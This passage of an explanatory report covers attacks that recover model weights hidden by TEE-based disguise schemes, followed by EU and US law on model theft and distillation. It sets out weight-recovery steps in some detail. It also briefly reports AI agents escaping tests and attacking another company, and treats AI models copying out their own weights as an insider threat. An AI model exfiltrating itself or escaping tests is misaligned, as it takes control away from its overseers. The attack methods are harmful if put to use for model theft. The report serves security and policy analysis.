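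In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke this design using only the public model and the disguised weights, with no queries. In the example, the third number varies far more between columns than the other two, which suggests that it contains the mask. If the attacker ignores the third number, all three public columns match the correct disguised columns again, with similarities of at least 0.98.

In a real layer the shared vector can point in any direction, so the attack uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the columns vary most. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured this, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees off. The attack then removes that direction and matches all the columns at once, so that no two public columns are paired with the same disguised one. Finally, it estimates each column's scale and its multiple of the mask, and reverses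 both. The recovered weights keep the company's fine-tuning, because the attack restores the disguised weights themselves and uses the public ones only for comparison.

Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put at least 99.92% of columns in the right place. The three copied classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. An attack on the language model BERT took less than 12 seconds. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact public model that the private model was fine-tuned from.

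ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. They showed only that breaking ArrowCloak could be written as a problem of similar form. They needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Without that proof, breaking ArrowCloak could still be easy, just as 15 is easy to factor even though factoring large numbers is hard. Chiang and colleagues independently identified a flaw in the argument in July 2026. The statistical conditions that the designers set offered no protection either. All 73 protected layers of the BERT model met them, and the attack still recovered the order of every column.

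An obvious repair is to use more shared vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a task that has two possible labels.

| Shared mask vectors | TEE's arithmetic, compared with doing the multiplications itself | Columns placed correctly | Copy agrees with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.4% |
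| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.1% |

With two labels, 48.1% agreement is no better than random guessing, so 512 vectors defeat this attack. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. These are counts of operations, and running times depend on the hardware.

### One attack on several designs

Zhou and colleagues found that the weight disguises of seven published designs use only four operations. They either add a sparse mask S (one that changes few weights) or a low-rank mask L (one built from a few shared vectors), or they scale or reorder columns. Any affordable combination of the four can be written as

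disguised weights = (W + S + L)·D·Π

Their attack, Collapse, targets this general form. Some designs regularly change their secrets so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long, but Collapse exploits those changes. Each new version of a layer hides the same private weights behind a different low-rank mask. Such a mask affects only a few of the layer's hundreds of directions, so the attacker can learn from one version what another hides. The attacker needs four versions of each layer and first puts their columns in the same order by testing which groups of columns depend on one another. They then remove the masks, use the public model to find the original order, and train the result on labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data.

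The table shows the average over ten combinations of model and task, including language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Design | What the TEE keeps secret | Copy's average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NNSplitter (2023) | the few replaced weights | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | the order | 90.6% |
| TSQP (2025) | the scales | 90.5% |
| LoRO (2025) | a low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | scales, mask and order | 90.3% |
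| All four operations together | everything above | 90.0% |
| No protection | nothing | 91.1% |
| Whole model in the TEE | all the weights | 62.5% |

In the last row, the attacker has only the public model and the same small set of labelled examples. By this measure, the disguises gave almost no protection. They would have looked secure to anyone who tried only the obvious attack of training directly on the disguised weights, which produced models with about 40% accuracy, worse than starting from the public model.

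Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once and tested the disguises instead of the complete systems. The 62.5% also depends on the small number of labelled examples. The phone's owner can label as many photographs as they like, so an attacker with queries alone could probably do better.

They propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and several rows together. Collapse averaged 62.2% against this disguise, close to the query-only result. But they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they explicitly do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

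### What the disguises cost

These designs do little arithmetic in the TEE, but they save less time than one might expect because most return to the TEE at every layer for functions such as ReLU. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype of ArrowCloak, one block of BERT took 923 milliseconds. The GPU's calculations took 6 milliseconds, while moving data in and out of the TEE and restoring results took 850. The prototype's TEE code was in Python, so a finished product should be faster.

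Mao and colleagues, who designed the competing system Amulet, found that TSQP and TEESlice take roughly two to three times as long to run as Amulet. Given Amulet's slowdown, TSQP and TEESlice would take very roughly 6 to 14 times as long as an unprotected model. Mao and colleagues put ArrowCloak's running time at about 1.5 times that of TSQP.

### Mixing the whole table

Amulet (December 2025) saves time by entering the TEE only twice, at the start and end of each use. It multiplies each table of weights on both sides by secret matrices full of random numbers:

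disguised weights = Q₁⁻¹·W·Q₂

The layer's input is already multiplied by Q₁, which cancels Q₁⁻¹, and its output is multiplied by Q₂, ready for the next layer. Every disguised column is a mixture of all the private columns, so none keeps its direction. To apply ReLU outside the TEE, Amulet temporarily turns the mixing into a reordering hidden inside a larger table. This takes extra storage, so a protected ResNet-18 is 32% larger than the original and a protected ResNet-152 is about three times its original size. The TEE also has to prepare new secrets for each use, which takes about 0.7 seconds for BERT, though it can do this while the device is idle.

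Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the data visible on the GPU contains no information about the weights of any single layer, however often the attacker uses the model. They extend this conclusion to the whole model. The proof assumes that the TEE is secure, that it generates fresh secrets for each use, and that it chooses the mixing matrices uniformly from all invertible ones. The published design instead fills the matrices with random numbers between −1 and 1, which produces a different distribution, so the proof does not strictly apply to it.

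There also seems to be a gap in the attention layers of language models. Amulet has to disguise the input and output of such a layer with the same secret matrix N. If an attacker multiplies two of the layer's disguised tables, the other secrets cancel and leave

N⁻¹·(W_v·W_o)·N

where W_v and W_o are private. This product has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers characteristic of a matrix) as W_v·W_o itself. For BERT, that would reveal 768 numbers that depend on about 1.2 million weights. This is far from a copy, but it is more than the zero information claimed. An attacker with the public model also knows approximately what W_v·W_o is, and the earlier attacks started from similar knowledge. Whether a working attack could be built on this is unclear.

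MirageNet (January 2026) protects convolutional networks. It subtracts a combination of shared random kernels from each kernel, then adds decoys and shuffles everything. The TEE keeps the proportions of the combination, the shuffling order and the precomputed noise. Zheng and colleagues report that the best existing attacks do no better than random guessing against this protection. Their overhead figure is unusable because the abstract still contains a note to replace it with the real value.

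The efficient version they describe subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer. This combination is again a single shared mask, so subtracting one disguised kernel from another would cancel it. An attacker would still have to deal with the decoys and the shuffling. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested MirageNet or Amulet.

### Why new designs keep failing

Designers have mostly tested their disguises against the attacks known at the time. ArrowCloak stopped ArrowMatch but was broken about a year later. The main evidence for MirageNet is also that existing attacks fail against it. Such tests show that a thief needs a new method, but not how hard it is to find one. Several of the new methods that succeeded used standard linear algebra.

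A company can make the attacker's work harder by training its model from scratch, because ArrowMatch, Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak all rely on a related public model. But training from scratch is expensive, and it would not have stopped Saini and colleagues, who needed no public model.

TEESlice is easier to justify than the disguises, because the weights it leaves outside the TEE were never private. Its protection still depends on a secure TEE and on how well the system hides the data passing in and out. If it reused a small stock of noise to save time, it could have the weakness that Saini and colleagues found. If the phone maker supports running the whole model in the TEE with the accelerator, as TZ-LLM and FlexServe do, the lesion company has little reason to accept these risks, since both systems generate answers at nearly full speed.

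## Where does the EU AI Act name model theft, and why?

The Act names model theft once, in a recital about the most capable general-purpose models, and treats it as a risk to the public rather than a commercial loss to the developer. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that help to explain its articles but impose no duties. The corresponding duty is in Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity but does not mention theft.

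Neither text applies to the lesion classifier. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The classifier only labels moles, so it is not a general-purpose model. It comes under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which use a different phrase.

### The wording

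*Recital 115*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says a provider's cybersecurity should take into account accidental leaks, "unauthorised releases", attempts to get round safety measures, and defence against "cyberattacks, unauthorised access or model theft". It suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through access controls. This is advice about what providers "should" consider and what "could" help them.

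The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The Commission therefore could not fine a provider merely for ignoring Recital 115. It would have to show a breach of Article 55(1)(d), which requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The recital still matters because it helps to interpret "adequate", which is vague. A company that kept hackers out but let any employee copy the weights to a laptop would find it hard to argue that its protection was adequate, because the recital mentions accidental leakage.

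According to *Recital 114* in the same European Commission edition, the protection should be adequate whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system or product.

For high-risk systems, Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks including "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define this term either. Recital 76, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's AI Act Explorer, gives adversarial attacks and membership inference as examples of attacks on trained models. Membership inference threatens the confidentiality of the training data, so this example does not settle whether copying the model also counts as a confidentiality attack. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues puts membership inference and model extraction under one heading, which is some support for counting both. Article 15 does not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed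 it to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### When each phrase entered

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, the European Parliament added rules for these models, which it called foundation models, and introduced the phrase "confidentiality attacks". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement in December 2023.

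| Text | Most capable general-purpose models | High-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No separate rules | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | "Appropriate levels" of cybersecurity, among other qualities | Adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
| Final Act, 2024 | Adequate cybersecurity in Article 55; "model theft" in Recital 115 | Keeps confidentiality attacks; Recital 76 mentions membership inference |

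The term "model theft" therefore entered the Act during the closing negotiations, between June 2023 and the compromise text of 26 January 2024. In October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets through operational security and through cyber and physical access controls. Recital 115 lists the same four things in the same order and suggests similar controls, so its drafters probably borrowed that part from the G7 text. But the G7 passage does not contain the words "model theft", and it is unclear who proposed them.

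Two well-known leaks happened around this time. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The upload came two days after the compromise text, so it cannot have prompted the wording. The LLaMA leak came early enough to have influenced it, but the recital does not mention that leak, and a leak by someone with permission to use the model is closer to "unauthorised release" than to theft.

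### Why theft would be a systemic risk

The reason given in Recital 115 is that cybersecurity protects against systemic risks from malicious use or attacks. Neither that recital nor Recital 114 mentions the developer's investment, revenue or intellectual property.

The recitals also do not explain how a theft would create such a risk, but it is fairly easy to infer. A thief can train away the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot see how the copy is used or cut off the thief's access. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider cannot recall a stolen copy.

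The *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary EU code on how providers can meet their duties, supports this inference. It lists a model's vulnerability to theft and to losing its guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. It also exempts some weaker models from security measures, which would make little sense if the aim were to protect the developer's property.

### What providers commit to

Article 55(2), as reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX, lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code expressly leaves open whether a signatory complies, so signing does not guarantee compliance.

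In Commitment 6, which uses the recital's terms, signatories commit to keeping the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Each signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that might copy their own weights out.

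Appendix 4 lists measures for reaching the goal. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective and phase measures in as its model becomes more capable.

| Where the parameters are exposed | Main measures |
| --- | --- |
| In storage and transit | A register of every device and location that holds them; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device; encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
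| In use | Decryption only into memory that loses its contents without power; an attested TEE "as appropriate" |
| Through internal software | Explicit approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the code; limits on the rate of output |
| To staff and to the model itself | Background checks; training on insider threats; sandboxes that isolate the model |
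| In the data centre | Entry for required staff only; regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |

The other measures depend on the register. A developer may make many copies of the parameters while training and testing a large model, and it cannot encrypt or monitor a copy it has forgotten.

Limiting the rate of output slows theft because model files are large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could send that file out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need almost four months if the servers could send out only 100 kilobytes per second. At about four bytes per token, that limit would still allow 25,000 tokens of text per second. The Code sets no figure, and a popular service would need a higher limit.

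Most of the measures apply to "unreleased" parameters. These probably include the parameters of a model offered through an API, since customers receive only the model's answers. Commitment 6 lasts until the parameters are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them.

The Code recommends the same kind of server TEE that Chuang and colleagues broke by inserting a device into the machine. The TEE's protection therefore depends partly on inspections of the data centre, and a company that rents its servers has to trust their owner to carry out those inspections.

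### Which thieves the measures would stop

The Code also cites a report from RAND, a US research organisation, as an example of relevant guidance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each matched to a kind of attacker. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop that kind of attacker.

| RAND level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
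| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The Code's "non-state external threats" match the third row almost exactly, with euros in place of dollars, so a signatory's goal must reach at least roughly Level 3. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors" and account for what the model can do. For a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, these actors should include foreign intelligence services, but the Code leaves this choice to the signatory.

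Many of the measures in Appendix 4, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and prompt software updates, are ordinary good practice, but moving up from level 3 takes more than a bigger budget. Against the strongest states, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for work with the weights, physical limits on how much data can leave, and special hardware that runs a model without exposing its parameters. Isolation slows down research, and the special hardware still needed development. Nevo and colleagues expected level 5 to take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

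Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. Before a model goes on the market, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report states the security goal and explains how the measures meet it. Signatories publish at most a summary, and can leave out anything that would help an attacker or reveal sensitive commercial information.

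### When the commitment does not apply

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it when a better model is free. Every release of a strong open model therefore exempts some closed models, even though their owners would lose as much money from a theft as before.

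This exemption could be difficult to apply because a model might be worse than a downloadable rival at mathematics but better at finding software vulnerabilities. The Code gives no rule for such a case, though its purpose suggests giving more weight to dangerous skills. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act has no equivalent exemption, so the Commission could still find the protection of a model exempt under the Code inadequate.

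Signatories must protect a model until its parameters are "made publicly available for download", but the Code does not specify by whom. Read literally, this wording ends the commitment once a thief posts the weights online, as happened to LLaMA. It might even exempt every weaker model on the market. A regulator might object that a company should not escape its duty through its own failure, but by then securing the remaining copies would achieve little. If the thief keeps the weights private, the commitment clearly continues.

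### Reporting a theft

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by listing particular harms, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The theft of model weights does not obviously fit this definition until someone uses them to cause such harm.

The Code fills this gap for its signatories, who commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Signatories also commit to sending an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

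A company that has not signed could argue that it does not have to report a theft. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, sees a similar problem with incidents in which AI agents attack other companies. He argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but that it may not cover future incidents.

The five-day period also starts only when the company notices an incident. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that AI companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A careful thief who copies a file might leave even fewer signs than an agent that attacks another company.

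### What the Commission has done so far

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover (dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

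The first requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for all of them, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

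Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security, and that about twenty others had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

The security questions covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies reduce the risk of humans or AI stealing the model. This is close to the recital's wording, which suggests that the Commission treats theft as something Article 55 requires providers to prevent. The full questions are not public, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked about specific measures such as the register of copies or encryption. The Commission also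 asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor their models after release.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from tests, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The questions included how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the two companies had changed their security practices in response. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the follow-up to October and cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. None of these reports describes anyone stealing a model's weights, so the Commission's reading of "adequate" protection against theft has not yet been tested.

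Formal proceedings would give the Commission stronger tools. Under draft procedural rules, it could order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Critics worry more about whether it can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. This applies especially to security, where a provider chooses its own goal, reports on its own measures and has good reasons to keep the details secret.

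### Does distillation count?

If distillation counted as "model theft", providers would have a stronger duty to defend against the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. No decision has interpreted the phrase.

The best argument that the recital covers distillation is the recital's purpose. If stolen weights are dangerous because they give someone a model's skills without its safeguards, a student model trained on that model's answers can be dangerous for the same reason. The security field also uses "theft" broadly enough to include distillation, since MITRE applies the word to the harm caused by extraction. And many of the alleged distillers used fraudulent accounts, which could count as "unauthorised access", another item on the recital's list.

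The rest of the passage doesn't fit distillation well. Leakage and unauthorised release both expose the model itself, and most of the suggested remedies protect files, servers and buildings. A distiller breaches none of these and collects answers that the provider chose to sell. A paying customer who breaks the terms of service by training on those answers has not obviously bypassed any cybersecurity measure.

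The Code also supports the narrower meaning. Under its definition, exfiltration requires accessing or transferring the weights or associated assets from secure storage. The stated aim of one measure, output rate limiting, is to prevent the exfiltration of parameters. It applies to interfaces that have access to those parameters, so it does not appear to be a general cap on customers' queries. The Code cannot settle what the Act means, but it shows how the drafters of the main guidance understood the problem.

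The attack by Carlini and colleagues on the last layer of commercial language models falls between copying a model through queries and stealing its stored parameters. They obtained actual parameters, as a thief would, but calculated them from answers that the API returned to any customer. "Model theft" could reasonably cover this, since the attacker ends up with part of the model. The Code's definition of exfiltration fits less well, because nothing left secure storage.

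On balance, the narrower reading is more convincing. A company that faces a fine of 3% of its turnover should be able to tell what it must prevent, and a single undefined phrase in a recital is a weak basis for a duty to stop customers from learning from a model's answers. Distillation can still fall under the Act, because another part of Article 55, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 55* (2024), requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. If a distillation campaign could give someone a model with dangerous cyberattack skills and no safeguards, the provider would have to consider that risk whether or not the campaign counts as theft.

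## When is copying a model unlawful, and who must prevent it on devices?

Breaking into the lesion company's servers and taking the model is a crime in every EU country. But a customer who copies the model from the app on their own phone may not be breaking any law, especially if the company left the file unencrypted. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company, it will have to take some precautions against copying, but it will have a lot of freedom to choose which ones.

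### What Article 15 asks of the lesion app

The lesion app is almost certainly a high-risk system. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis is class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act treats an AI product as high-risk if it needs such an assessment under any of the product laws the Act lists, including this regulation. The Act's scope rule, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the same duties to a company based outside the EU if it sells the app there.

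The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed these duties, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The first group covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. The lesion app belongs to the second group, even though it is sold on its own, because it is high-risk as a medical device.

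Under Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may also limit AI Act requirements where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well. The Medical Device Regulation already requires protection against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working as intended. Copying the model doesn't stop the app from working, so this rule is not an obvious substitute for protection against copying.

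Article 15(5) requires measures against confidentiality attacks only "where appropriate". Its general aim is resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying a model alters none of these. Nolte and colleagues conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act's cybersecurity rules require resilience against disruptions of performance. On that view, copying would matter mainly because it helps an attacker prepare another attack, such as photographs that fool an image classifier.

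The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, defines model theft more broadly than the more convincing reading of the term in Recital 115. Its definition covers copying a model or its parameters, or sufficient parts of them, through direct access or by sending inputs and observing outputs. The draft classes all of this as a confidentiality attack. Copying the app's file would therefore count as model theft, and apparently so would training a student model on the app's answers. However, Recital 115 concerns different models, and a standards committee cannot decide what the Act means.

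The draft is not entirely consistent. A note describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting observable outputs, responses or interfaces, which poorly fits copying a file from storage. The draft also leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so it may add little on ordinary file encryption.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, put the draft out for comment in May 2026, and a catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. Following the standard will be voluntary, but if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

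*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that the duty applies to the whole system and not directly to the model inside it. A provider should assess the system's risks and can make up for weaknesses in the model with measures elsewhere. The guidance warns that this may not always be enough, and that some systems using new AI techniques may be unable to comply. It addresses the Commission's original proposal for the Act, which did not mention confidentiality attacks.

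No authority has yet applied these rules to a model on a phone, so we can only infer what they require of the lesion company. They probably require it to encrypt the file, because that takes little effort. They are less likely to require a TEE, because that depends on the phone makers' cooperation. The company could also keep its best model on the server, return only labels from the app, and test how easily someone can fool the classifier using a stolen copy. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so the company's assessment should concentrate on harm to patients rather than on its own lost sales.

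### The Cyber Resilience Act and ordinary apps

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, including apps. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, a manufacturer must protect the confidentiality of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data, "personal or other", for example by encrypting it.

A high-risk product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it counts under Article 12 of that Act as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer can't ignore confidentiality attacks. An app that ranks job applicants could use this route, but the lesion app cannot,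 because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation.

Suppose the lesion company also sells an app that names garden plants. This app is not high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply, although the company could follow prEN 18282 voluntarily. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply. Its duty to protect "personal or other" data is broad enough to include model parameters, but what it requires depends on the risks the company identifies. If a copied plant model would harm nobody except the company, the company could probably leave the file unencrypted. That would be harder to justify for a model that recognises faces to unlock a door, because a thief could study the copy to find images that open the door. Data protection law separately requires appropriate security for any personal data the app processes, such as photographs of people.

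### Small models and encrypted weights

Article 55's duty to secure the most capable general-purpose models will rarely reach a model small enough for a phone. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A language model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 2% of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of the largest models, but that would be surprising for a model this small.

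It is less clear whether the duty covers a compressed copy of a much larger model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. This suggests that the duty would still apply if the provider rounded a systemic-risk model's parameters to make it fit on a laptop. A student model trained separately on the larger model's answers looks more like a new model. No authority has decided either case.

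A developer's security commitment under the Code of Practice would end if it made the parameters of such a model public. The better reading is that shipping the model in encrypted form does not make them public, because anyone can download the file from an app store but cannot read it without the key. Shipping it unencrypted arguably does, even if the licence forbids copying, because anyone can read the parameters with an ordinary unpacking tool.

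The Code seems to be written for servers. The register of devices it calls for would be difficult to keep for millions of customers' phones. The Code also leaves unclear whether parameters that customers hold in encrypted form count as "unreleased", which determines whether many of its measures apply.

### What the owner can do about a copy

The lesion company's main remedy in the EU is the Trade Secrets Directive (2016). It protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model parameters can meet all three conditions while they remain on the company's servers. If someone steals them from there, a court can order the thief to stop using them, withdraw products built on them and pay damages. The court can also act against a buyer who knew, or should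 have known, that the model was stolen.

A model in an app is harder to protect. If a free tool can unpack the file, a court might well find that its contents are readily accessible and that the company took no reasonable steps to keep them secret. Encryption helps with both problems, and it doesn't have to be unbreakable, because the directive requires only steps that are reasonable in the circumstances.

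The directive also allows people to learn a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product. Either the product must be available to the public, or the person examining it must possess it lawfully and have no valid duty not to learn the secret this way. A competitor who installs the lesion app and reads the decrypted model from memory could rely on this rule.

The company can forbid disassembly in the app's licence, but it is unclear how much this helps. Grammatically, the condition about a valid duty applies only to products in someone's lawful possession, not to products available to the public. Recital 16 of the directive suggests that contracts can restrict reverse engineering more generally, although other laws may limit such contracts. A court could therefore read the rule either way for an app that anyone can download.

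Copyright protects the app's code. The Software Directive (2009) lets a lawful user decompile a program to make another program work with it, if the information needed for this is not otherwise readily available, but not to develop a substantially similar program. In *Top System* (2021), the Court of Justice also allowed decompilation to correct errors. Neither exception covers a competitor who uses Ren and colleagues' tool to copy the code that prepares photographs and displays diagnoses. The company would have a good copyright claim against that competitor, whether or not the model itself is protected.

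Whether copyright protects the weights themselves is unsettled. EU copyright protects only an author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Justice held in *Football Dataco* (2012) that significant labour and skill are not enough. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, but an optimisation procedure sets each weight. A company might argue that the weights are part of a computer program, though they look more like data that the program uses.

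The EU also has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but in *British Horseracing Board* (2004) the Court held that investment in creating the data does not count. The right is therefore a poor fit for weights, because training creates them. The right may protect the company's collection of mole photographs if the company invested in gathering existing ones.

Contract law might fill some of these gaps, since the company can forbid customers to copy the model or to train another one on its answers. But the Software Directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program study how it works while running it, and a contract cannot remove that right. In *SAS Institute* (2012), the Court also held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. A user of the lesion app could cite both rules, although labelling 50,000 photographs to train a competing model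 goes well beyond ordinary study. A hospital that uses the API receives no copy of the program, so a ban on distillation is probably easier to enforce against the hospital than against the app's users.

If the weights have no protection, the company may have more freedom to restrict their use by contract. In *Ryanair* (2015), the Court held that the owner of an unprotected database could impose contractual limits that the Database Directive forbids for protected ones. The same reasoning might apply to weights, but no court has said so. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

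The table gives the likely position for each kind of copying. No EU court has ruled on most of these cases.

| What the copier did | Trade secret claim | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied an unencrypted model from the app | Weak | Good if they also copied code | Possible if they accepted the licence |
| Read an encrypted model from memory | Uncertain | Good if they also copied code | Possible if they accepted the licence |
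| Trained a student on the model's answers | Weak | Very weak | Better against API customers than app users |
| Took the model from the company's servers | Strong | Good if they also copied code | Good against employees and contractors |

### How US law differs

US trade secret law also protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the federal statute, reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a competitor who takes apart the lesion app could use much the same defence as in the EU.

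Tiwari, a graduate law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that distillation "is not obviously illegal" in the United States. The most promising precedent for a model's owner is *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants had hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website, then used them to build a competing service. Any visitor could request a quote, but in 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than any person could. In 2024 the court confirmed that the defendants' scraping was improper.

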